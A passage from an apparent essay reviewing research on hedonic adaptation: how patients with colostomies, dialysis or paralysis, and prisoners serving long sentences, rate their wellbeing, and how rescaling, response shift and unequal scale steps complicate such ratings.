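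A less well-known result points the other way. In *After Adversity Strikes* (2011), Peeters, Smith and colleagues apparently studied the same patients, since they too contacted 107 people at the same hospital and excluded 11. They used a broader measure of wellbeing, which included how often people felt calm, energetic or depressed, and found that whether an ostomy was permanent had no significant effect on it. A sample of this size could easily miss a real effect. Still, permanence may affect how people judge their lives more than how they feel day to day, a possibility that Smith and colleagues raised.

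If the effect is real, taking away someone's last chance of regaining what they lost could make them more satisfied without improving anything else in their life. A rise in satisfaction after a loss becomes final would then be poor evidence that the finality made the person better off.

### What outsiders and patients get wrong

Patients might also say their lives are going well while feeling bad from hour to hour. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested this in people with kidney failure in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. In dialysis, a machine filters the patient's blood for about three hours, and most patients need this three times a week. They must also restrict what they eat and drink. For a week, 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education carried handheld computers that prompted them at random times to rate their mood from −2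 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant).

The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. A study of this size had a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.23 or more, but the results are still compatible with patients averaging up to about 0.3 points lower. Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who felt worst may have been the most likely to refuse. Even so, the patients who did take part and judged their wellbeing good overall were not experiencing large amounts of misery.

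The patients also judged their own mood fairly accurately. Before the week began, everyone had estimated their mood in a typical week. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, the patients' estimates averaged 0.78 and the healthy people's 0.67. The healthy people had rated their own mood too low, and they also failed to foresee how well they would adapt if they were on dialysis. The difference between how patients rate their lives and how outsiders imagine them therefore seems to come largely from outsiders' mistakes.

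Even people in close contact with patients can misjudge their wellbeing. Undark describes a study led by the neuroscientist Dorothée Lulé on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people and can leave them locked in. The study compared 89 patients with 86 caregivers and 102 healthy people. Both caregivers and healthy people overestimated how depressed the patients were and underestimated their quality of life.

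Outsiders can also underestimate how bad a condition is. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that people in pain rated life with pain as worse than pain-free people did. The researchers had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign. Healthy people can easily see and dread a wheelchair or a feeding tube, but they may hardly think about pain. Pain is also easy to overlook in locked-in patients. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients were in pain, and most of those in pain had not told clinical staff. An observer who trusts reports of contentment could still miss suffering that patients do not mention.

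Patients also make mistakes when predicting their own wellbeing, especially early on. Peeters and colleagues followed 37 people who had recently lost a limb. About six weeks after surgery, their wellbeing averaged 56.2 out of 100. They expected it to reach 63.4 three months later, but it was 56.1. New colostomy patients expected to gain about ten points in their first month but gained about four.

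Healthy people imagining a disability thus expect too little adaptation, while people who have just become disabled expect too much. Peeters and colleagues think the two groups are making different comparisons. A healthy person compares life with a colostomy to life without one. A new patient takes the colostomy for granted and imagines the coming months, perhaps with a general belief that people get better with time. The amputees may also have improved a lot in the six weeks between surgery and the first survey, and reasonably but wrongly expected this to continue.

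The same belief seems to affect memory. After one month, the colostomy patients recalled gaining about nine points, more than twice their actual gain. Someone who says they have improved a lot since an accident may therefore be describing how they think recovery goes. This is a reason to prefer the panels to studies that ask people afterwards how much they have adapted.

### How much life people would trade

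The evidence above consists of ratings, but researchers can also ask patients what they would give up to be rid of their condition. The most common method is the time trade-off. A patient imagines having a fixed number of years left with the condition, then says how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. If *x* years in full health seem as good to them as *t* years with the condition, the value of life with the condition is *x/t*. A value of 1 means as good as full health, and 0 means no better than being dead.

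*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study in which colostomy patients imagined having ten years (120 months) to live. The median patient would have given up 18 of those months to have normal bowel function for the rest. This gives life with a colostomy a value of 102/120, or 0.85, where 1 would mean that a patient would give up no time at all.

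Eighteen months is a lot to give up for people whose mood, on Loewenstein and Ubel's account, was close to normal. The exact figure deserves some caution, because the choice is hypothetical and depends on how people feel about a shorter life as well as about the colostomy. A parent of small children might refuse to give up any time, however much they hated the bag, while someone who dreads extreme old age might willingly give up a year.

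The answers also depend on whom researchers ask. *Misremembering Colostomies* (Smith, Sherriff et al., 2006) surveyed 95 people with a colostomy, 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as people who had never had one did.

This is a problem for the view that the best judge between two lives is a person who has lived both. The researchers suggest that the former patients, once healthy again, may have inferred how bad the colostomy had been from a general theory of what colostomies do to people, much as the public does, instead of remembering it. The exaggerated memories of improvement in Peeters's study fit this explanation.

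*Happily Hopeless* suggests that the former patients in the 2006 survey might instead have been remembering a bad time quite accurately. Their colostomies had all been reversible, and patients with reversible colostomies were the ones who did not adapt. Many of the current patients presumably had permanent colostomies and had got used to them. The two groups may therefore have disagreed because their experiences had been different. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after a reversal to decide between these two explanations.

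### Contentment without indifference

Colostomy patients who report nearly normal moods would still give up more than a seventh of their remaining lives to be rid of the colostomy. Loewenstein and Ubel repeatedly found similar gaps between mood and choice in patients with other conditions. Several explanations are possible, and each implies something different about how well off the patients are.

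Patients' reports might overstate their wellbeing if they have lowered their standards. A moment that a dialysis patient rates as "pleasant" may be less pleasant than one a healthy person rates the same way. The data from the handheld computers could not rule this out, because they were also people's own ratings.

Patients may instead give up so much because they overestimate how happy they would be if they were healthy. Peeters and colleagues cite some evidence for this, from research in which people waiting for a kidney transplant expected a larger improvement in wellbeing than they later reported. If so, a hedonist can dismiss the 18 months as the result of a mistaken prediction.

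Loewenstein and Ubel prefer a different explanation, that people care about more than how they feel. People want their lives to have meaning, and to be able to do things, even things they may never do. Mood measures leave this out. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a government guided by mood alone would risk treating an increase in paraplegia as no loss to anyone, although people with and without paraplegia agree that it is better to be able to use one's legs.

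The third explanation is probably at least partly true, because it would be strange if people wanted working bowels, kidneys or legs only to improve their mood. But we can't tell from the trade-off figures how much it explains, because a patient who overestimates the happiness that health would bring and a patient who simply values being able-bodied can both offer 18 months.

Whichever explanation is right, the colostomy patients still wanted what they had lost. They had adapted emotionally without forming an adaptive preference, like the prisoner who is cheerful by the third year but still wants to get out. The happy locked-in patients may be different. Bruno and colleagues suggest that these patients had reordered their needs and values, while the unhappy ones had been unable to give up their old values. This is conjecture, because nobody had recorded the patients' values beforehand or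 asked how many years of life they would give up for a cure. A patient who has stopped wanting to walk and one who would give up years of life to walk again can both rate their lives at +3, and asking what they would sacrifice is probably the only way to tell them apart.

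## Self-reported wellbeing in prison and after release

Prison deliberately takes away people's liberty but may leave their bodies unharmed. A prisoner who can walk, read and work but cannot leave resembles the resident of the closed institution more closely than a paralysed patient does.

Lawyers have argued about whether prisoners adapt because the answer might affect sentencing. In *Happiness and Punishment* (2009), the legal scholars John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur argued that hedonic adaptation upsets the usual way of matching sentences to crimes. A new prisoner's happiness drops but climbs again as prison becomes familiar, so the later years of a long sentence hurt less than the first. The effects of having been in prison are harder to get used to. Even after a short stay, someone can lose their marriage, friends, job prospects or health, and those losses continue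 after release. If this is right, a sentence twice as long causes much less than twice the unhappiness, and short sentences do more harm than their length suggests.

Critics rejected the whole approach, arguing that the severity of a punishment does not depend on what the punished person feels. Wildeman, Turney and Schnittker note in *The Hedonic Consequences of Punishment Revisited* (2014) that the legal scholars David Gray, and Dan Markel with co-authors, took this position. On this kind of view, severity depends on what the state takes away, so two people who serve five years in the same conditions have received the same punishment, even if one is cheerful by the second year.

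The critics' claim is about punishment, not wellbeing. A hedonist could accept that the cheerful prisoner is doing well and still think the state has punished him heavily by taking five years of his liberty. So the critics could be right about sentencing even if contented prisoners are as well off as they say. Their argument also doesn't affect the factual half of Bronsteen's case, which researchers can test.

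### Fathers in and out of custody

Wildeman and colleagues used a survey of new, mostly unmarried parents in 20 large American cities. They analyzed the answers of 3,145 fathers, who rated their life satisfaction from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied) when their child was three and again when the child was five.

| Situation at the later survey | Men | Satisfaction at earlier survey | Satisfaction at later survey |
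|---|---|---|---|
| In prison or jail | 204 | 2.718 | 2.515 |
| Free, but in custody at some point since the earlier survey | 349 | 3.007 | 3.127 |
| Neither | 2,592 | 3.343 | 3.357 |

At the later survey, the men in custody were 0.84 points less satisfied than the men with no recent custody. But they had already been 0.63 points less satisfied two years earlier, which is about three quarters of the later gap. Many of them had also been depressed, out of work or using drugs.

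However, the kind of men who go to prison does not explain all of the earlier gap. By the time of the earlier survey, 93% of the men later found in custody had already been locked up at least once. Their figure of 2.718 therefore does not reflect life before prison, and previous sentences may have helped to lower it.

Being in custody was associated with satisfaction 0.83 points lower before adjusting for the men's characteristics, and 0.52 points lower after adjusting for background, impulsivity, drug use, work, relationships, health and earlier satisfaction. A fixed-effects model estimated the loss at 0.47 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which is well within the range that Lucas found for disability. This estimate is more than twice the drop in the custody group's own average, probably because some of these men were already in custody at the earlier survey, so their satisfaction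 was already lower.

Men who had been released were 0.22 points less satisfied than men with no recent custody, but almost all of this difference disappeared after the adjustments, and the fixed-effects estimate was slightly positive. Wildeman and colleagues concluded that prison makes people much less happy while they are in it and that their happiness recovers afterwards, which is nearly the reverse of what Bronsteen and his co-authors had proposed.

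Both halves of that conclusion need some qualification. The researchers controlled for whether a man had been in prison before, and more than three quarters of the recently released men had. If a first prison sentence does lasting damage and later ones add little, this study would find no lingering effect. It could also miss released men who were doing badly, because 36% of the fathers in the original survey did not take part in the later one, and those who did were better off on average.

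The data did not include how long each man had been in custody. An average loss of half a point could equally mean that everyone loses half a point and does not regain it, or that new arrivals lose a full point and men who have served several years have regained most of it. Wildeman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how fast prisoners adapt. Their data therefore cannot support their claim that judges will not misjudge the pain of prison in the way they would if prisoners adapted.

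Of the 204 men in custody, 74 reported lower satisfaction than they had two years earlier, but 55 reported higher satisfaction. Those 55 had previously averaged only 1.76, and more than half had shown signs of major depression. The researchers attributed their improvement to earlier misery, not resilience. Some of it may be the usual rebound from an unusually low answer.

### How distress changes during a sentence

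Most of the studies that follow prisoners through their sentences measure distress instead of life satisfaction.

The beginning of imprisonment is usually the worst part. Van Ginneken's *The pains and gains of imprisonment* (2023) reviews research that consistently finds high distress and a raised risk of suicide and self-harm among people who have just entered prison or are awaiting trial. Findings about what happens next are less consistent. Morse's *Doing Well While Doing Time* (2022) cites some studies in which prisoners' mental health gradually improves and stabilises and others in which it gets worse the longer they are confined.

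Morse's own data come from interviews with 326 men in Arizona near the start of their time in medium or higher security, and again after six and twelve months. Almost half said that things had improved over the previous six months, and about a quarter said so at both follow-ups. These men were more likely to have a prison job or a place on a programme, and their mental symptoms had eased somewhat. The other men's symptoms had worsened slightly. Reports of change are weak evidence by themselves, since the colostomy patients in Peeters's study recalled twice as much improvement as they had experienced. The symptom scores are better evidence, and they suggest that some men adapt within a year while others do not.

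The longest follow-up, and one of the smallest, is *Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates* (Zamble, 1992), which tracked 25 men for more than seven years from the start of long sentences. Their low moods and boredom decreased considerably, and they showed no sign of general deterioration. Over time, they spent more time working, socialised less with other prisoners and received more visits. But after several years they did not find prison life significantly more desirable or rewarding, and they saw as many problems in it as before.

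Zamble's prisoners thus seem to have felt better even though their opinion of their situation did not improve. This may be partly because they paid less attention to it. Crewe, Hulley and Wright report in *Swimming with the Tide* that Zamble found the men kept up their emotional ties outside, thought more and more about the future, and sometimes seemed to live in a world of their own inside the prison.

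An adaptation share can't be calculated from this study, because nobody measured the men's wellbeing before they were imprisoned. Zamble's prisoners were also atypical in having seven years to adjust. The average stay in an American prison is a little over two years, and stays in local jails are often much shorter.

### When coping changes the person

If prisoners' troubles ease while the prison stays the same, the prisoners must have changed. Hulley, Crewe and Wright (2015), in *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment*, argue that prisoners serving very long sentences change profoundly. They surveyed 294 men in England who had received life sentences at age 25 or younger, with at least 15 years to serve before they could be considered for release. They also interviewed 126 men, most of whom had filled in the survey.

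The survey listed 39 problems. For each one, the men rated how often they had it and how hard it was to deal with, both from 1 to 5. Multiplying the two ratings gives a severity score of up to 25, with 0 for a problem a man never had. The table shows average scores for five problems, grouped by how much of their minimum term the men had served.

| Problem | First sixth | Up to a third | Middle third | Final third | Past the minimum |
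|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing somebody | 19.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Feeling the sentence is unfairly long | 17.1 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Having to follow other people's rules | 16.5 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Feeling no control over one's life | 12.2 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Officers making life harder | 10.5 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 5.0 |

Most problems were less severe among men further into their sentences, but only 14 of the 39 differed significantly between stages. Those 14 did not include following other people's rules or having no control, the two problems in the table most directly about lost freedom. Across the whole sample, having to follow rules was the fourth most severe problem, and feeling suicidal was the least severe.

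The table covers different men at different stages of their sentences, so it does not show how any individual changed. Most of the significant differences also depend on the last column, which contains only about 20 men. The newest prisoners were eight times as likely as that group to be serving 20 years or more and far more likely to deny their guilt, which would make any sentence feel unfair. The researchers had also gone to open prisons, which have much lighter security, to find men near the end of their sentences, so better conditions may explain some of the decline.

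Earlier researchers gave a shorter version of the questionnaire to samples of 18 to 49 men. They found similar answers at different stages of a sentence and took this as a sign that long-term prisoners learn to cope and that the harm does not build up. Hulley and colleagues think this is too optimistic, arguing that a problem can fade because coping with it has changed who the prisoner is. Men described becoming colder, more detached and unable to trust anybody. One said friends who visited him had told him he was no longer himself and was "just existing".

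On this account, a man who has stopped needing closeness will miss people less, and his severity score will fall. A man who still loves his family and has found a good way to bear the separation will also score lower. Researchers can't tell the two men apart from the questionnaire, although only the first has lost the ability to be close to people, and that loss might hurt him most after his release.

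Other researchers believe that a prisoner's core self stays in a kind of deep freeze and that people readjust once they are out. Hulley and colleagues cite a study by Liem and Kunst that counts against this, in which some people who had served long sentences still distrusted others after release, found relationships and decisions difficult, and felt that they did not belong anywhere. But it is hard to know how much of the change in the English men was due to prison, because nobody had assessed them beforehand. Their average age at sentencing was under 21, and most people change a good deal between 20 and 40 wherever they spend those years. The researchers hope to survey the men again every five years, which would at least show how individuals change as they serve their sentences.

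*Swimming with the Tide*, which draws on the same project and adds interviews with 21 women, describes a happier side of the same process. In the first years, prisoners were angry and bewildered, and they used what little control they had to fight the sentence. Later, most accepted it, treated prison as the place where their lives were now taking place, and looked for useful ways to spend the time. They felt they could shape more of their lives than newcomers did, although their legal position had not changed. Many thought accepting the sentence was essential for psychological survival. A man in his forties with a 25-year minimum term said he would otherwise have become depressed or suicidal.

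The two accounts are compatible, since someone can gain a sense of purpose and lose warmth in the same ten years. Neither implies that these prisoners stopped wanting to get out. Crewe and colleagues report that many prisoners well into their sentences still felt desperation and resentment beneath the surface. They had accepted the sentence because they could do nothing about it, which is different from preferring it.

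### Prisoners who report good lives

Some prisoners rate their lives highly. In 2020, five men serving sentences in a medium-security prison in Arizona interviewed 386 fellow prisoners, well over half of the unit. They asked the Cantril ladder question, which has people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible). *The Best Possible Life in Prison* (Sutton, 2021) reports that 40% chose step 7 or higher, 33% chose step 5 or 6, and 27% chose step 4 or lower. Over the same months, between 49% and 54% of the American public chose step 7 or higher. The 356 prisoners who answered all the questions Morse needed gave an average rating of 5.68.

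The gap between the prisoners and the public is smaller than most people would probably guess. The comparison is rough, because the men had volunteered, and they were talking to people they lived with and might not have wanted to look weak. It is also unknown how they would have rated themselves before prison. In the American survey, the fathers found in custody had been less satisfied than other men two years earlier, so prisoners might well score below the public even if prison had no effect on them.

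Older men were more likely to be on the higher steps of the ladder, as were men who found meaning in life, felt they were functioning well or thought they had something to pass on to others. The last three associations are less informative than they look. For example, the scale for functioning well includes the statement "I am a good person and live a good life", so it partly measures the same thing as the ladder question. Men in a relationship were less likely to choose step 7 or higher, perhaps because it is hard to maintain a relationship from prison.

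Sutton found no significant link between satisfaction and either time served or time left. This may not be evidence against adaptation, because the men had already served almost ten years on average. If most adaptation happens in the first year or two, few of them would still have been adapting.

Morse applied a stricter test to the same survey, counting a man as having high wellbeing only if he was on step 7 or above and also scored highly for meaning, for functioning well and for contributing to others. Ninety-one of the 356 men met this test, including about 39% of those serving life sentences but only 24% of the rest. The higher share among men serving life fits the finding that patients with permanent ostomies became more satisfied than those waiting for a reversal. However, the 39% represents only about 15 men, and in the same analysis high wellbeing was slightly less likely with each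 further year served.

A few prisoners say prison improved their lives. "Coming to prison was the best thing to happen to me", one told van Ginneken. In an English study that she cites, 48% of 160 imprisoned men reported at least moderate personal growth from their imprisonment. Researchers disagree about whether such growth is real or lasts after release. Prisoners may also have practical reasons to say they have changed.

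Even if the improvement in wellbeing that some prisoners report is real, it may have little to do with getting used to lost freedom. These prisoners include women who had escaped violent partners and men who had been unable to stop taking drugs outside. Prison took away some of their options, but it also removed a danger or an addiction that had already been limiting their lives, so they can sincerely report being better off inside without having adapted to losing their freedom.

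### Lost liberty and the rest of prison

All these studies measure the effect of prison as a whole. Besides liberty, prisoners lose their privacy, their jobs and most of their contact with the people they love, and some live in fear of violence. Unhappiness among prisoners therefore does not by itself show that they mind being unfree.

Wildeman and colleagues partly separated these losses. They checked whether the fathers in custody were less satisfied because their finances, relationships, parenting or health had got worse, and found that these changes explained only about 15% of the drop in satisfaction. They attribute the rest to the direct effects of being locked up. But those effects include everything that happens in prison, from confinement itself to isolation and bad treatment, and the survey had no information about the men's experiences there.

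Van Ginneken notes that imprisonment causes distress even in countries such as Norway, whose prisons are reputed to be exceptionally humane. This suggests that violence and squalor are not the whole explanation. The rest may not be due to lost liberty alone, because prisoners in Norway are also separated from their families. In the English survey, missing somebody was the most severe problem, ahead of having to follow rules. Someone confined with everyone they cared about would be just as unfree but might be much happier.

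The most direct evidence comes from asking prisoners to rate different hardships separately. At the end of their first year, 266 of the men in Morse's Arizona cohort rated how hard various things had been over the past six months, from 0 (not hard at all) to 4 (extremely hard). Missing freedom averaged 3.12, physical conditions such as noise, food and lack of privacy averaged 1.86, and conflicts with staff or with other prisoners averaged about 0.9. The men may have taken "freedom" to mean everything outside, including their families, and some may have played down conflicts because staff were nearby during the interviews. Still, the gap between missing freedom and poor conditions is large.

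Morse also sorted the men by how well they were doing in three respects: their own mental state, their dealings with other people and the physical environment. Missing freedom was quite or extremely hard for 93% of the 86 men who were doing well in none of these, and for 61% of the 120 who were doing well in at least two. Much like the colostomy patients, most of the men who were coping best had therefore adapted but still minded what they had lost. Only 16 of the 266 said that missing freedom was not hard at all, and 12 of them were among the 120 who were doing well. Morse warns that some of these men may have come to depend on the institution, in which case their good scores would be a poor sign of how they were really doing.

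## Other reasons a satisfaction score can recover

A prisoner's rating of his life can rise from 5 to 7 because his life has improved. It can also rise because he now means something different by a 7, or because he has learned which answers cause the least trouble. Most studies so far recorded only the number, so some of the recovery they found may come from changes in how people answer.

### How the same 7 can stand for two levels of wellbeing

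Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, treat a survey answer as the result of two steps. A person has some level of wellbeing, which nobody else can observe. They then place it somewhere between the worst and the best life they consider possible. In symbols, the reported score is

R = (h − k) / d

where h is the person's wellbeing, k is the level they would now call 0, and d is the length of one step on their scale. All three are in units of the person's original scale, so at the start k is 0, d is 1 and the reported score equals h.

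Suppose that before the resident entered the closed institution, her wellbeing was 7 and she reported a 7. Years later, the best life she can imagine for herself is one she would once have called a 7. The ten steps of her scale now span only 7 of the original points, so d is 0.7. If her wellbeing is 4.9, she will report 4.9 / 0.7 = 7, the same score as before, although she is 2.1 points worse off.

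The bottom of the scale can move too. Someone who has been through terrible months may put 0 at a level that would once have been −5, while the top stays at 10. Each step on the new scale then covers 1.5 units of the old one, so a person whose wellbeing is 5.5 on the old scale reports a 7. This may have raised some of the locked-in patients' scores, since their scale ran down to the worst period they could remember.

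Rescaling can also hide a gain. Peeters and colleagues followed amputees who expected to improve over three months but reported no change. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* raises the possibility that rescaling was responsible. If the amputees' standards rose as they recovered, their scores could have stayed flat despite a real improvement.

Rescaling is one of three changes that Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, grouped as response shift. People who become seriously ill may adopt new standards (rescaling), change their priorities, or change their idea of what a good life is.

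A change of priorities can raise a score even if the person uses the scale in the same way. Imagine a climber who injures her spine and afterwards rates her health at 3 and her friendships at 8. If she cares about both equally, her overall rating is 5.5. If she comes to care four times as much about her friendships as about her health, it rises to 7, though neither has changed. Adopting a new idea of a good life is a larger change. A man who used to judge his life by his achievements might start judging it by how peacefully he lives with other people, and stop counting his achievements altogether.

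In *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010) argue that researchers should stop using the term because it mixes measurement errors with true causes of change in quality of life. Rescaling is a measurement error because the score changes while wellbeing stays the same. New priorities and new ideas of a good life may be real gains, depending on the theory of wellbeing. Most desire theorists would say that the climber is better off because her life now contains more of what she wants. For a hedonist, it depends on whether her days feel better. An objective theorist could reply that her health is as bad as it was and matters just as much, even though she cares less about it.

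An adaptive preference is often this kind of change, so a researcher who corrected for all three sorts of response shift would remove adaptive preferences from the data as if they were mistakes. Without any correction, the researcher would count rescaling as happiness.

### Detecting a changed scale

The usual test for rescaling is to ask people to rate their past again. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces it to a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues examined a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme, yet in interviews they described it as beneficial. Howard's team suspected that the participants' standards had changed, perhaps because they had become better at noticing dogmatism in themselves. The team proposed asking people at the end how dogmatic they were now and, immediately afterwards, how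 dogmatic they had been at the start. Both answers would be on the same scale, and the difference between the original and new ratings of the starting point would measure the response shift.

Howard's method only works if people remember their past accurately. The colostomy patients in Peeters's study recalled gaining more than twice as much in a month as their ratings at the time had shown. They may have misremembered, or they may have remembered correctly and changed their standards, in which case the larger gain is the true one. Howard's method relies on the second explanation, but the ratings fit both equally well.

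Anchoring vignettes don't rely on memory. Researchers describe a fictional person's life and ask people to rate it on the same scale they use for their own. If someone gives the same vignette a 5 one year and a 7 three years later, their scale has probably moved, and the researchers can adjust the person's rating of their own life to match. Economists and political scientists have mostly used vignettes to compare different people or countries, which requires assuming that everyone understands the description in the same way and rates fictional people by the standards they apply to themselves.

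Those assumptions are particularly doubtful for people who have lost a freedom. Suppose the vignette describes a man who uses a wheelchair. A woman who has used one for three years may rate his life higher than she did before because she knows more about what such a life is like. The adjustment would treat what she has learned as a change of scale and lower her own score, possibly erasing a real recovery. A vignette about something unrelated to her injury, such as a man with money troubles, would be safer but might miss rescaling that affects only her judgements about health.

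A third approach is to interview people about how they chose their number. *A 'short walk' is longer before radiotherapy than afterwards* lists typical questions, including "Did you compare yourself to someone or something?" and "How did you arrive at your response?" Such interviews can uncover changes like the one in the study's title. A patient might report no difficulty with a short walk both before and after treatment, but have a much shorter walk in mind the second time.

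*What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* describes interviews with 100 people in the United Kingdom. Many of them never used the top of the scale, and major shocks appeared to change what the points on it meant to them. The interviews also supported earlier evidence that life satisfaction scales are valid.

People often choose a number within seconds and work out their reasons only when someone asks. They may then sincerely describe reasoning they never consciously did. Interviewers may also find response shift because they are looking for it. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies of response shift in health, found that all 14 inferred it had occurred. A method that always finds response shift can show what it looks like but is poor evidence of how common it is.

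Another approach uses statistics to look for changes in how satisfaction is related to people's circumstances. Prati and Senik cite research by Schwartz and colleagues that used it to show that people with spinal cord injuries rated their quality of life quite differently over the five years after the injury. This approach doesn't rely on people's memories, but it cannot separate rescaling from new priorities, which is the most important distinction for judging whether a recovery is real.

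### Ukraine and the lockdowns

Prati and Senik tried to correct for rescaling in whole populations to explain why reported satisfaction in many countries has hardly risen over decades of economic growth. People may have adapted to being richer and be no happier than before, or they may be happier but now grade their lives more strictly.

Prati and Senik estimate what wellbeing would have looked like if the second explanation, a changed scale, were entirely correct. They use surveys in which people rate both their present life and their life some years ago. They compare the remembered rating with the one people gave at the time, allow for faulty memory, and attribute the rest of the difference to a changed scale.

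To estimate the memory error, Prati and Senik surveyed about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that nobody's scale changes much in that time. In the second survey, people rated their life of two weeks earlier 0.12 points lower than they had at the time. Prati and Senik also assume that this error is the same over five years as over two weeks. They support this with data from 557 British people, whose average error in recalling their income was about the same after two years as after one. But people may well misremember their happiness differently from their income, especially their happiness before a war.

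The equation has too many unknowns to solve without also assuming either that the bottom of the scale stays fixed while the top moves, or that both ends move together by the same amount. The table gives both results where they differ. Corrected figures are in units of the scale in a base year, which is the first period for the United States and Ukraine, 2016 for France and 2022 for Germany.

| Country and period | Reported, earlier | Reported, later | Corrected, earlier | Corrected, later |
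|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 | 7.11 | 6.59 | 12.68 or 17.21 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 | 4.67 | 4.66 | 2.66 or 3.26 |
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 | 7.69 | 7.30 | 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.61 |

Ukrainians rated their lives the same in the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion as they had in 2018. But when interviewers in 2023 asked where they had stood five years earlier, the average answer was 6.56, almost two steps higher than the 4.66 people gave in 2018. Prati and Senik add 0.12 to adjust for memory, raising the figure to 6.68. If the whole scale moved, both the scale and wellbeing fell by about 2 points. If only the top moved, each step shrank to 4.66 / 6.68, or about 0.7, of its old length, and wellbeing fell to 3.26 on the old scale. On this account, Ukrainians were much worse off but had lowered their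 idea of the best life open to them.

In every American survey in the series, people rated their past below their present, as the usual belief that life improves with time would lead them to do. Ukrainians rated their past above their present, so that belief can't explain their answers. The memory correction from richer countries is not a serious problem either. Prati and Senik advise against using 0.12 outside Western countries, and data from South Africa suggest an error nearly four times as large there, but a larger correction of this kind would make the estimated fall in Ukraine bigger.

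Ukrainians may have been judging the circumstances of 2018 instead of recalling how they had felt, which is harder to rule out. The economist Richard Easterlin thought that people generally answer questions about past happiness this way. Someone living through air raids knows that 2018 was better in obvious respects, and might now rate it 7 even if they rated it 5 at the time. Ukrainians' present score of 4.67 could then reflect real adaptation. The two surveys also interviewed different people, and millions of Ukrainians left the country in between.

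The lockdowns of 2020 are closer to lost freedom, because governments restricted almost everyone's movements at once. Reported satisfaction rose slightly in both Germany and France. But when Germans looked back in 2022, they rated 2020 at 6.58, well below the 7.17 they gave 2019. The French data are a better test because interviewers asked people during the pandemic. In 2020, French respondents gave their present life and their life a year earlier the same average rating, 6.72, so the small corrected fall in the table comes entirely from the adjustment for memory. In most other years French respondents thought their lives had improved, so 2020 does stand out, but the large drop in Germany may be partly due to hindsight.

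Prati and Senik offer several checks on their corrected measure. In one, among 990 British people, changes in the corrected measure correlated at 0.53 or 0.60 with how much better or worse people said they felt than a year before, compared with 0.34 for changes in the ordinary score. This is only limited support for the measure. When both ends of the scale move together, the corrected change is today's rating minus today's rating of last year, apart from the constant for memory, so it naturally agrees with a question in the same survey that asks people to compare the two years.

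They also estimated the effect of disability, using German data from the 1980s that included 348 new cases. A new disability lowered uncorrected life satisfaction by 0.14 points over a year. Corrected for rescaling, the effect was −0.15 if the whole scale moved and +0.09 if only the top did. None of the three figures was clearly different from zero, so the correction did not uncover a large hidden loss. The estimates cover only one year, though, and rescaling after a disability might take longer.

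Many people think the scale they use to rate their lives has changed. Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans about the previous five years, and 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen, while 20% said it had fallen. Only 30% thought neither end of their scale had changed.

Prati and Senik point out that rescaling and real adaptation produce identical scores and that no study has definitively separated them, so they do not claim to have shown that rescaling is the right explanation. They expect the truth to lie between the ordinary score, which is right if there is no rescaling, and their corrected score, which is right if there is no adaptation. For Ukraine in 2023, that range is about 2.7 to 4.7, which includes both a severe loss and no loss.

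### Unequal steps

A separate objection to satisfaction scores is that the steps between them may not be equal. Going from 3 to 4 may take a larger improvement in someone's life than going from 7 to 8. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur examine how much this matters.

Kaiser and Lepinteur first asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to position the eleven points of a life satisfaction scale along a line, so that the gaps between points matched how they had used the scale. They scored each result by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal gaps and 1 means that one gap takes up the whole line. The average score was between 0.15 and 0.20. Their preferred estimate was 0.174, which means that gaps typically differed from the average gap by about half its size. About a third of people said they had wanted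 all the gaps to be equal.

Because this task is demanding, the researchers compared it with other methods. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which shows how much actual height each step covers. The score was 0.14.

Next they reran the regressions from over 80 economics papers, most of them about wellbeing. This produced more than 40,000 estimates, most of which the papers had never printed, and the researchers looked for the smallest change in the spacing that would overturn each one. Hardly any of the main wellbeing results that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level changed sign under spacings as uneven as people seem to use. Weaker results were more fragile, and about a quarter of all the wellbeing estimates, including those for minor control variables, could change sign.

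Statistical significance was less secure. Results with a p-value below 0.001 almost always remained significant at the 5% level, whatever the spacing. But about 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance under a plausible spacing.

Comparisons of effect sizes were the least reliable. In an example using American data, assuming equal steps between points on the satisfaction scale meant that a person on a median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. With plausible unequal steps, the figure ranged from $186,000 to $312,000.

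The adaptation share also depends on comparing the sizes of changes in score. If a woman's score drops from 7 to 4 after an injury and climbs back to 6, she has regained two thirds of her loss, provided the steps between points are equal. If the step from 6 to 7 is twice as long as the other two, she has regained only half. Unequal steps could therefore change a precise share such as 52% or 32%, but they probably don't overturn the finding that scores partly recover. Stockel's study of British panel members did not assume equal steps and still found some recovery.

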